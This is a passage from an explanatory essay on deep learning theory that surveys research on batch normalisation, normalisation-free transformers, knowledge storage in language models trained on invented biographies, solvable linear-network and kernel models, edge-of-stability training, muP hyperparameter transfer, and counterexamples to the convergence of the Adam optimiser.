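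Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, therefore had to choose a measure before testing the explanation, and they began with the mean and variance of each layer's inputs. They trained VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR10 and added random noise after the batch normalisation layers, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained much better than that network and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation.

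They also measured how much each layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. The most striking case was a 25-layer linear network learning to reproduce Ax, a deeper version of the example in the alchemy talk. The plain network had almost no shift. In the normalised network, the gradients before and after an update were nearly uncorrelated, yet it trained much better.

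Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient remains a good guide over longer steps. Early in training, gradients changed nearly a hundred times less along a step in the normalised network. They proved that, under certain conditions, adding a normalisation layer tightens the limits on how fast the loss and its gradient can change. Other ways of normalising also smoothed the loss and helped training, even though they made the layers' inputs less stable. This evidence is weaker than their evidence against covariate shift, because they did not run the equivalent test of keeping batch normalisation while making the loss rough again.

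Transformers mostly use *layer normalisation* or a close variant, which rescales the numbers at each position in the sequence separately and doesn't look at the rest of the batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced these layers with a scaled tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly linear for small values and squashes large ones:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

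Zhu and colleagues replaced the normalization step in each of a transformer's normalization layers with tanh(αx), where α is a single number learned for each layer. An image transformer's accuracy on ImageNet went from 82.3% to 82.5%, and language models with 7 to 70 billion weights finished within 0.01 of the training loss they reached with normalization. So these transformers don't need to compute means or standard deviations. Training collapsed when the tanh was removed and α was kept, which shows that they do need the squashing.

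*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces layer normalisation with tanh(αx), where α is learned, but this removes less than the title suggests. Throughout training, α closely followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the network had learned a rough substitute for normalisation. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a similar function that handles extreme values more like layer normalisation. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) finds another S-shaped function that outperforms both tanh and layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA. The result may not apply to batch normalisation, which tanh did not replace well in older convolutional networks.

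### Invented biographies

If a language model knows where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have seen the same question and answer during training. With text from the internet, it is hard to tell which. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. They used templates to write six-sentence biographies and trained a model with 124 million weights on these alone. Then they trained it further on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The architecture and training settings stayed the same while the biographies varied:

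| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly but couldn't use the facts to answer questions. A model more than five times larger, trained with 1,350 exposures to each person, also failed.

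To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. With a single fixed biography, they could hardly predict the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from everything that came earlier, such as the birth date and university, and not from the name alone. A question supplies only the name. With five varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could predict nearly every fact before the text had mentioned any of them. The one partial exception in the fixed biographies fits this account: the birth date always came right after the name, and the model answered 33% of those questions correctly. (Getting from a fact back to the name is a separate problem, known as the reversal curse.)

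When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, accuracy on other people, who had only unvaried biographies, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Mixing questions into the training data from the start raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. But questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in normal training, and Allen-Zhu and Li compare the result to studying to pass the test. They recommend that developers rewrite rare but important texts in several ways before training on them.

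*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the dataset and also treats varied wording as crucial. It favours this design because no fact can be worked out from another, which separates recall from reasoning. But real facts are often connected, and connections can make recall harder. In the original data, a person's work city depended on their employer, and models found it the hardest fact to retrieve from a name. An experiment with fully independent facts can't reveal this problem. As for scale, Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with 20 million invented people and a model with a billion weights. They also cite another group that confirmed the results on a language model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on ordinary text.

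### When one change is several

Changing one ingredient shows its effect only within the range tested, and the settings held fixed may favour one version. Zhu and colleagues mostly reused settings developed for layer normalisation, but in language models they had to tune the starting value of α, and wider models needed smaller values. Two older methods of training without normalisation needed much lower learning rates than the original to work at all. After a search for better rates, they reached 74% and 77% on a task where layer normalisation reached 82%. Keeping the settings fixed shows what happens if someone swaps a component and changes nothing else, while retuning shows how well each version can do.

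A change can also alter more than researchers intend. Random labels remove the pattern connecting images to classes, but they also force the network to label similar images differently. Zhang and colleagues noticed that networks began to fit random labels sooner when the images were also replaced with noise, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. Random labels may therefore be hard to fit partly because the images are similar.

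The noise experiment on batch normalisation has a similar complication, because the plain network couldn't train at all when Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to it. Unstable inputs can evidently harm training, and batch normalisation may protect against this by rescaling the input at each normalisation layer, which keeps shifts from building up from layer to layer. The experiment refutes the claim that batch normalisation works by keeping every layer's inputs stable, but preventing this build-up could still be part of the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to add shifts that later normalisation layers can't remove.

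## How well do exactly solvable models predict real training?

An experiment that changes one ingredient of training can show that the ingredient matters, but not how large its effect will be in a network nobody has trained yet. A solvable toy model gives a formula for the effect, which researchers can check against real training runs. These formulas have been accurate for some quantities but not others.

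### Deep linear networks

The two-layer linear network from the alchemy talk is one of the solvable cases. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out its whole course of training. They begin by assuming *whitened* inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Everything the network can learn from the data then lies in a single matrix Σ, which records how strongly each output goes together with each input. Like any matrix, Σ splits into *modes*:

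$$\Sigma=\sum_k s_k\,p_k q_k^{\top}$$

Each mode links a pattern q in the inputs to a pattern p in the outputs with strength s. In data about living things, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

They also assume that the starting weights are aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own route through the hidden layer and none interferes with another. Each mode then needs only two numbers, a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it. With very small steps, gradient descent gives the same equations as in the alchemy example:

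$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

Time t counts training steps, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The output depends only on the product u = ab, which measures how much of the mode the network has learned. The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u and

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

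Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

Here u₀ is the starting value and t₁/₂ is the time at which the network has learned half of the mode. Suppose every mode starts at 0.001. A mode with s = 4 reaches half strength at about 1.04τ, and one with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final value. The strong mode stays below a tenth of its final strength for the first 0.76τ, then rises to nine-tenths in another 0.55τ. Plateaus followed by sudden improvement are familiar from the training of nonlinear networks, but they also appear in this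 model, which has no nonlinear function.

### Which assumptions matter

The second layer is essential for learning strong modes first. *The Optimization Trajectory of Two-Layer Linear Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two-layer network with a single layer, which can represent exactly the same functions. A single layer that starts from zero follows u = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, about 0.69τ. In the two-layer network, strong modes come first because the speed at which each layer's weight changes depends on the size of the other layer's weight.

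Starting the modes at 0.000001 instead of 0.001 also roughly doubles the gap between the two half-way times, from 2.4τ to 5.0τ. Without whitening, some input directions can vary more than others. Even a single layer then learns at different speeds in different directions, so the strength of the link alone no longer determines the order of learning.

The alignment assumption is mostly for convenience. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks that started from small random weights, the modes competed, but the formula still described the curves well, apart from a delay. They then trained a network with tanh functions on 32 artificial items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree so that closely related items shared more features. This nonlinear network also learned the modes in order, along similar curves.

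That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs satisfied the whitening assumption by design and small starting weights keep tanh near zero, where it is almost linear. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match probably depends on the problem, and they do not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear range. The order of learning seems to carry over to nonlinear networks better than the formula does. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones, although the definition of "simple" differs in almost every study.

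The model also predicts that, if the modes start out aligned, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of layers, and the number of training steps levels off as layers are added. Saxe and colleagues observed both effects when they trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST handwritten digits. With ordinary random starting weights, however, the number of steps grew with depth. Multiplying many random matrices stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks the rest to almost nothing, so most of the error signal never reaches the early layers.

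Random *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate space without stretching it, avoid this problem, and deeper linear networks that started from them needed no more training steps than shallower ones. Saxe and colleagues calculated that 100-layer tanh networks should also pass error signals back with little distortion if they start from orthogonal matrices of the right scale. Practitioners could try this initialization on real networks whether or not the exact learning curves carried over.

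The two equations above also imply that a² − b² stays constant throughout training, another result that extends beyond linear networks because its proof doesn't require linearity. Saxe and colleagues traced it to a symmetry in which doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. According to Simon and colleagues, later researchers extended the idea to nonlinear networks. Networks that replace negative numbers with zero have the same kind of symmetry, and therefore a similar conserved quantity when the training steps are very small. Ordinary training violates these conservation laws slightly and predictably.

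### Linearising in the weights

A deep linear network gives up nonlinear functions of the input and keeps the products of weights. The opposite simplification keeps the nonlinear functions but treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights θ near their starting values θ₀:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Training then depends on the *neural tangent kernel*, which compares the gradients of the output for two inputs:

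$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

If the output for x′ is too high by r and the squared-error loss is ½r², one gradient step on x′ lowers the output for x by ηK(x, x′)r. The kernel therefore measures how much learning from one example changes the output for another. In the linearised network, the kernel stays fixed, so researchers can compute it before training starts. The errors on the training examples split into independent patterns, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the kernel.

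The theory is accurate for networks that stay close to their linear approximation. It predicts the function that the network learns and, given the structure of the data, its average error on new examples. It also connects architecture to generalisation, because the architecture determines the kernel, and the kernel determines which patterns the network learns from few examples. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models come close to this regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use.

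Very wide networks can stay in this regime throughout training. If a network's output is a sum over n hidden units, divided by √n, then each unit's output weight has to change by only about 1/√n to change the output by 1. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. These small changes add up, while the hidden units respond to each input almost exactly as they did at the start. If we divide the sum by n instead, each weight has to change by about 1 to have the same effect, however wide the network is.

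Researchers call the first kind of training *lazy* and the second *rich*. The difference also appears at finite width. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. Only α, a number that multiplied the larger network's output, varied between runs. At α = 30, the weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. At α = 0.1, they grew and clustered around the target network's three directions.

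Lazy training therefore leaves out feature learning. Suppose the right answer depends on only a few directions in an input with thousands of coordinates. A rich network can learn those directions and respond more strongly to them, but a fixed kernel still reflects the random starting weights. Researchers have proved for several such tasks that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods. Kernel theory therefore tends to overestimate how much data ordinary networks need.

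### The edge of stability

The bowl-shaped loss from the alchemy section gives a more precise prediction. A loss of ½cx² has slope cx, so each step at learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηc. Once the curvature c exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature limit is 200. With a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9 and the error shrinks toward zero, but with a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1 and the error is 117 times its initial size after 50 steps.

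Near any point, a real loss resembles a bowl, and researchers call the bowl's steepest curvature the *sharpness*. Textbook analyses therefore assumed that when gradient descent with learning rate η works, the sharpness stays below 2/η and every step lowers the loss.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness during *full-batch* gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise. When it crossed that limit, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the bowl model predicts, and the loss jumped. The bowl model also predicts that training will then diverge, but it didn't. The sharpness settled at or just above 2/η, and the loss fell over the long run, though it went up and down from step to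 step.

They saw this in eleven small image networks with two different losses, in a transformer trained on text from Wikipedia, and in deep linear networks. They also trained a network at a learning rate for which the sharpness limit was 200, then switched to one for which it was 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit, which shows that the earlier learning rate had been keeping it from rising.

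Staying below the limit would have taken far more training steps. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of VGG, the image network from the batch normalisation experiments, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 during training. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished in 329 steps.

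The bowl model correctly predicts the threshold at which gradient descent becomes unstable in many kinds of networks, but it wrongly predicts that training then fails. This limits the earlier comparison with the model of the Sun and one planet, because practical training often doesn't stay in the region where the bowl is a good approximation.

These measurements are limited because in practice people use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The sharpness then doesn't always settle, and nobody can calculate its level from the training settings, although larger steps and smaller batches lead to flatter regions.

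### Central flows

The missing factor is that curvature varies from place to place, as in a valley whose walls are steeper in some parts than in others. Let x be the position across the valley, y the position along it, and S(y) the steepness of the walls, so that the loss is ½S(y)x². The slope along the valley is then ½x²S′(y). As x swings between the walls, x² is positive on both sides, so every swing pushes y towards where the walls are less steep. Swings that start because the sharpness is too high therefore reduce it.

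A bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so this push is absent from it. To find the push in a real loss, mathematicians approximate the loss with one more term than the bowl has. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used that approximation to describe the path of the weights after averaging out the swings. When there is only one unstable direction, the averaged path follows

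$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

Here S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The first term lowers the loss, and the second lowers the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues chose σ² so that the two terms' effects on the sharpness cancel, which keeps it at 2/η. They imposed this balance because it appears in measurements, and they describe their reasoning as informal.

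On a transformer trained to classify images, the path predicted by the equation stayed close to the actual weights, while the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps drifted away. The predicted σ² also matched the measured size of the swings. The full theory handles several unstable directions at once and extends to RMSProp (Adam without momentum). It predicted smoothed loss curves for several practical architectures.

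This is unusually strong support for a theory that nobody has proved rigorously, because a wrong theory would be unlikely to predict both the path and the size of the swings. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead constructs a simple function that behaves in the same way and proves, for a large region of starting points, why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. According to the paper, simpler models, such as two-layer networks, can also converge despite high sharpness, but often end further below 2/η.

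Neither result explains why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues report proofs that it rises in deep linear networks, but no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones. The central flow also covers only full-batch training, and extending it to random batches is still an open problem.

### Tuning small networks to train large ones

The most useful practical result in this area is about choosing a learning rate for a model too large to tune directly. If the best learning rate changes with width, tuning a narrower model may not help. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks between 256 and 8,192 units wide on CIFAR-10. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold across those widths, and the widest network did very badly when trained at the narrowest network's best rate.

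They explain the problem with a linear network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input, n hidden units and one output, so it computes (V·U)x, where the lists U and V hold the n weights of the first and second layers. In the usual set-up, the entries of U have a typical size of 1 and those of V a typical size of 1/√n, which gives a moderate output at the start. One step at a learning rate of 1 adds θV to U and θU to V, where θ depends on the example and its error. The output becomes

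$$\left(V\!\cdot U+\theta\,U\!\cdot U+\theta\,V\!\cdot V+\theta^2\,U\!\cdot V\right)x$$

U·U is a sum of n squares whose average is 1, so it is about n. The output therefore changes 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256.

Dividing the learning rate by n shrinks the second term to about θ, which solves this problem, but it also shrinks the third to θ/n, so the first layer practically stops learning when the network is wide. The two layers therefore need different rates. *Maximal update parameterisation*, or μP, uses a rate proportional to 1/n for V and one proportional to n for U, and starts the entries of V at a typical size of 1/n. The second and third terms are then both about θ at any width, so both layers contribute to learning and training stays rich in the sense used earlier.

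Under μP, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same as networks got wider. Yang, Hu and colleagues then tuned small transformers and copied the settings to two large ones, Google's older language model BERT and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Loss, earlier settings | Loss, copied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million weights | 13 million | 1.995 | 1.970 |
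| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For GPT-3, tuning cost only 7% of what training the large model cost. When they copied settings between BERT models without μP, training diverged.

Yang, Hu and colleagues report two flaws in their GPT-3 comparison. The baseline mistakenly used a different attention mechanism, and the new model used higher numerical precision. The table also doesn't compare μP with equally careful tuning of the large models, though the researchers made that comparison on a smaller translation task. With the same amount of computing, tuning a model a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. The main benefit is therefore the computing saved on tuning, which grows with the size of the target model.

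Some settings don't transfer from a small model to a large one. The right amount of regularisation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and the best spread of starting weights changed with depth. The small model also had to be large enough for settings to transfer, for example with a width of about 256.

### Why it works at finite width

The theory behind μP describes what happens as width goes to infinity, which can't fully explain why the best learning rate for a small model also works for a large one. If the small model already behaved like an infinitely wide one, its loss would be as low as the large model's. The best learning rate must therefore stabilize at widths where the loss is still improving. Yang, Hu and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle.

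*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh et al., 2025) gives a precise condition for fast transfer of the learning rate from small networks to large ones. Suppose that at width n the loss is about n^(−α) above its infinite-width limit, and the best learning rate is about n^(−β) from its limit. The loss curve is flat near the best rate, so an error in the rate raises the loss by roughly the square of that error, or n^(−2β). Transfer is *fast* if this extra loss becomes negligible compared with the remaining gap in the loss, which requires β > α/2. If α and β are both 1, for example, making a network 16 times as wide shrinks the loss gap by a factor of 16 and the extra loss from the wrong learning rate by a factor of 256. The same condition determines whether tuning a small model eventually uses computing power more efficiently than tuning the large one.

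Proofs that networks meet such conditions exist mainly for simple cases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) showed that the best learning rate converges in deep linear networks with full-batch training. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that convergence alone doesn't make transfer fast. It studies linear networks that train for longer as they get wider, which is closer to practice than holding the training time fixed.

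*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested the explanation on transformers. μP works, although the paper lists three assumptions in its derivation that fail in practice. The derivation assumes far fewer training steps than units, whereas real training runs have far more. It also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the signals passing through the network, which never happens, and that the amount of data stays fixed as the model grows.

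To find out why, they tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and a standard set-up for AdamW, a variant of Adam. Nearly all the benefit came from the learning rate of the *embedding layer*, the table that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers. Raising this rate in the standard set-up made learning rates transfer about as well as under μP, and lowering it in μP made training unstable again.

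The experiment supports the mechanism in the toy model, even though the assumptions of the general theory don't hold. Three of the theory's four changes contribute little, but the standard set-up in this comparison already divided every layer's learning rate by the width. Based on the small linear network, this should prevent the output from blowing up but make the first layer learn too slowly. Yang, Hu and colleagues warned in 2022 that the word embeddings of wide transformers would barely learn under this remedy.

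### Is this becoming a theory?

In a paper published in April 2026 and revised that November, Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They want it to predict broad averages, such as the loss or the sharpness, rather than the value of every weight. They also prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, so central flows are closer to their ideal than many rigorous theorems are.

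Their evidence falls into five groups: solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, the theory of hyperparameters, and behaviour that very different networks share. In an example of the last, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Such regularities suggest that many details don't matter, which must be true for a toy model's results to apply to real networks. But the evidence that networks form similar internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

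Much of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the *discretisation hypothesis*, the belief that a practical network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, as a weather model's grid approximates the atmosphere. On this view, finite size saves money but generally makes the network perform worse. They say the hypothesis would be refuted by finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide.

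Simon and colleagues answer several objections to the search for a theory of training. One is that researchers have tried for decades without success. They reply that the field now has far more to measure and more people measuring it, and that other sciences took as long. They concede that nobody can yet derive the behaviour of a large language model from first principles, but say that partial theories can still be useful, as μP is. They also accept that a theory of training won't describe a model's personality or goals, and compare the levels of study to physics, biology and psychology. Some people expect AI to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues think that human experts will stay involved for a while, and that people who oversee AI need a theory they can understand. Their claim that experts will stay involved is the least secure, because it depends on a forecast of AI progress.

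A more damaging objection is that the theory has had few practical uses. Much of it explains effects that practitioners had already observed. The main exception is μP, which may not depend on the theory, since the calculation with two lists of weights takes a few lines and gives most of the prescription. Practitioners could also find the rule by measuring the best learning rate at several widths and fitting a curve.

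Simon and colleagues can point to other uses, including new optimisers and kernel-based methods for tracing a model's output back to its training examples. But the objection is largely right about the elaborate mathematics of infinite width, which gets more credit for μP than the practical result justifies. It is less convincing against toy models, because the short calculation is itself a toy model. Kalra and Barkeshli note that curve fitting needs compute-heavy searches of its own and may fail outside the range of the fit. Nobody would learn from it to treat the embedding layer differently unless they had already thought of varying that layer's learning rate separately.

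Others object that these models lack a theory of data. The random-label experiment showed that the same network and training method can generalise well or not at all, depending on the labels, so no account of the network alone can explain generalisation. The data enter the deep linear model only through the matrix Σ, and central flows and μP describe how training proceeds on a given dataset, but not what the network learns from it. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and list it among the field's open problems. To predict what a network will learn from English text, researchers would need a mathematical description of the structure in that text, and they don't yet have one.

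## What does a counterexample in a toy case settle?

A counterexample can refute a general claim without a theory of data. But people can still defend a narrower claim, as with the two-layer linear network, and the narrower claim is often the one they cared about.

### Adam on a line

Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for each weight x. One is an average m of recent gradients g, and the other is an average v of their squares:

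$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives every weight steps of similar size, whether its gradients are typically large or small. The settings β₁ and β₂, both below 1, determine how far back the averages reach. With the default β₂ of 0.999, v reflects roughly the last thousand steps, while with β₂ = 0.1 it reflects little more than the latest step.

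Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex losses (such as bowls and straight lines), even if the loss changes at every step, as it does when each step uses a new batch of data. Converging here means that the average *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed value of x, shrinks to zero. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found a mistake in the proof. The proof assumes that the effective learning rate α/√v never rises, but when gradients get smaller, v can fall and the rate may rise.

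They also built an example in which this ruins the result. There is only one weight, x, and it has to stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C above 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²). If C is 3, then β₂ is 0.1, and once v has settled into a repeating pattern, Adam moves like this:

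| Step in the cycle | Gradient | √v | Move, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The large gradient points the right way, but it raises v at the same step where Adam uses it, so Adam divides it by almost 3. Its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the next steps, so the small gradients keep most of their size. x therefore drifts upwards by 0.68 learning rates per cycle until it reaches 1, the worst point available. Reddi and colleagues proved by induction that, starting from 1, x returns there after every third step. Plain gradient descent moves x by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 learning rate per cycle, so x ends up at −1, the best point.

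This refutes the 2014 theorem, but nobody trains networks with β₂ = 0.1. At the default settings, √v stays near 1.91 throughout the cycle, so Adam divides all three gradients by about the same number and x drifts in the right direction, by 0.52 learning rates per cycle. Reddi and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result, that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the defaults, Adam fails on some problem of this kind. The large gradient has to be big enough, and rare enough that v decays between its occurrences. In one test with β₂ = 0.99, the loss was 1,010x once every 101 steps and −10x otherwise, and Adam again moved x to 1.

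Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far, which stops the effective learning rate from rising. AMSGrad restores the guarantee and did better than Adam in their experiments on small image datasets. However, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a counterexample to AMSGrad too, using a slight, non-convex variation of the same problem.

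### For every setting, or for every problem?

The stronger theorem looked alarming, because it covers the settings in everyday use: 0.9 and 0.999 by default, and 0.9 and 0.95 for GPT-3. Yet Adam kept working. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, a different group from the one behind the random-label experiment, explained why both can be true. Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then look for a problem that defeats them. Practitioners start with a problem and then choose the settings. The two results, slightly simplified, are

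$$\forall\,(\beta_1,\beta_2)\;\exists\,\text{problem: Adam fails}\qquad\qquad\forall\,\text{problem}\;\exists\,(\beta_1,\beta_2)\text{: Adam converges}$$

There is no contradiction, because Reddi and colleagues ruled out only a single pair of settings that works for all problems. Each problem may still have a pair that works for it. Their own test problem is consistent with this, since working through the averages shows that β₂ = 0.999 would also fail on it but β₂ = 0.9999 would send x to −1.

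To prove their result, Zhang and colleagues fix the number of batches in the dataset and limit how sharply the losses curve and how much the batches' gradients disagree. If β₂ then exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, and β₁ < √β₂, Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. How close depends on the noise in the gradients. If β₂ is small, Adam can diverge to infinity on some problem within the same limits. Zhang and colleagues also tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on MNIST and CIFAR10. Training error was low for almost any β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher when both were small.

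The theorem doesn't establish that the default settings are safe. The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), guarantees convergence only if 1 − β₂ shrinks like 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches. With a thousand batches, 1 − β₂ would have to be about one part in 10¹⁵, up to a constant, while practitioners use one part in a thousand or more. The paper doesn't claim that the threshold is tight. How the threshold changes with n is more useful than its size, because it implies that smaller batches (and therefore more of them) need a larger β₂. The paper cites a study of a language model with 1.2 billion weights in which the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above.

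Zhang and colleagues stress that the original counterexamples need a different number of batches for each pair of settings. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) remove this requirement in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They keep the three-step cycle and prove that, for every β₁ and β₂, some C slightly above 2 defeats Adam. The same pattern defeats the widely used variant AdamW and a newer optimiser, Muon. But the harm in this example is negligible at Adam's default settings. According to the paper's formulas, C would have to be within about 0.00005 of 2 to defeat Adam, and the average regret would then be below 0.00004 per step.

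Practitioners mostly ignored the dispute. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam remains more widely used than AMSGrad despite its weaker guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues list the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek language models among those trained with Adam. Ignoring the dispute was reasonable because practitioners had never relied on a guarantee for all problems and could see whether their own training loss was falling.

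### A bound that has to cover too much

Quantifiers also caused trouble for *uniform convergence*, the classical way to bound test error. Suppose a network learns from a random training set S. A uniform convergence bound is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sup_{h\in H}\;\bigl|\,\text{test error}(h)-\text{error of }h\text{ on }S\,\bigr|\le\epsilon$$

The bound has to hold for every function h in the class H at once, so nobody needs to know which one training will pick. The random-label experiment showed that H can't include every function the network can represent, so researchers turned to smaller classes of functions that training is likely to produce, such as those with small weights.

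In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that some newer generalization bounds got worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on m MNIST examples. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. They suspected that uniform convergence, the method used to derive the bounds, was at fault, and constructed a case simple enough to prove it.

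Each input in the example has a few informative coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than the number of training examples, m. The informative part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part z comes from a normal distribution with variance 32/D per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step at a learning rate of 1. Its weights are then 2mu on the informative coordinates and Σyᵢzᵢ, summed over the training examples, on the noise coordinates.

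We can work out how it does by multiplying its output by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer:

| Example | Informative part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier labels almost all new examples correctly because their noise is unrelated to the noise in the training set, and unrelated vectors in very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But if we replace the noise z in every training example with −z, the same classifier gets all of those examples wrong.

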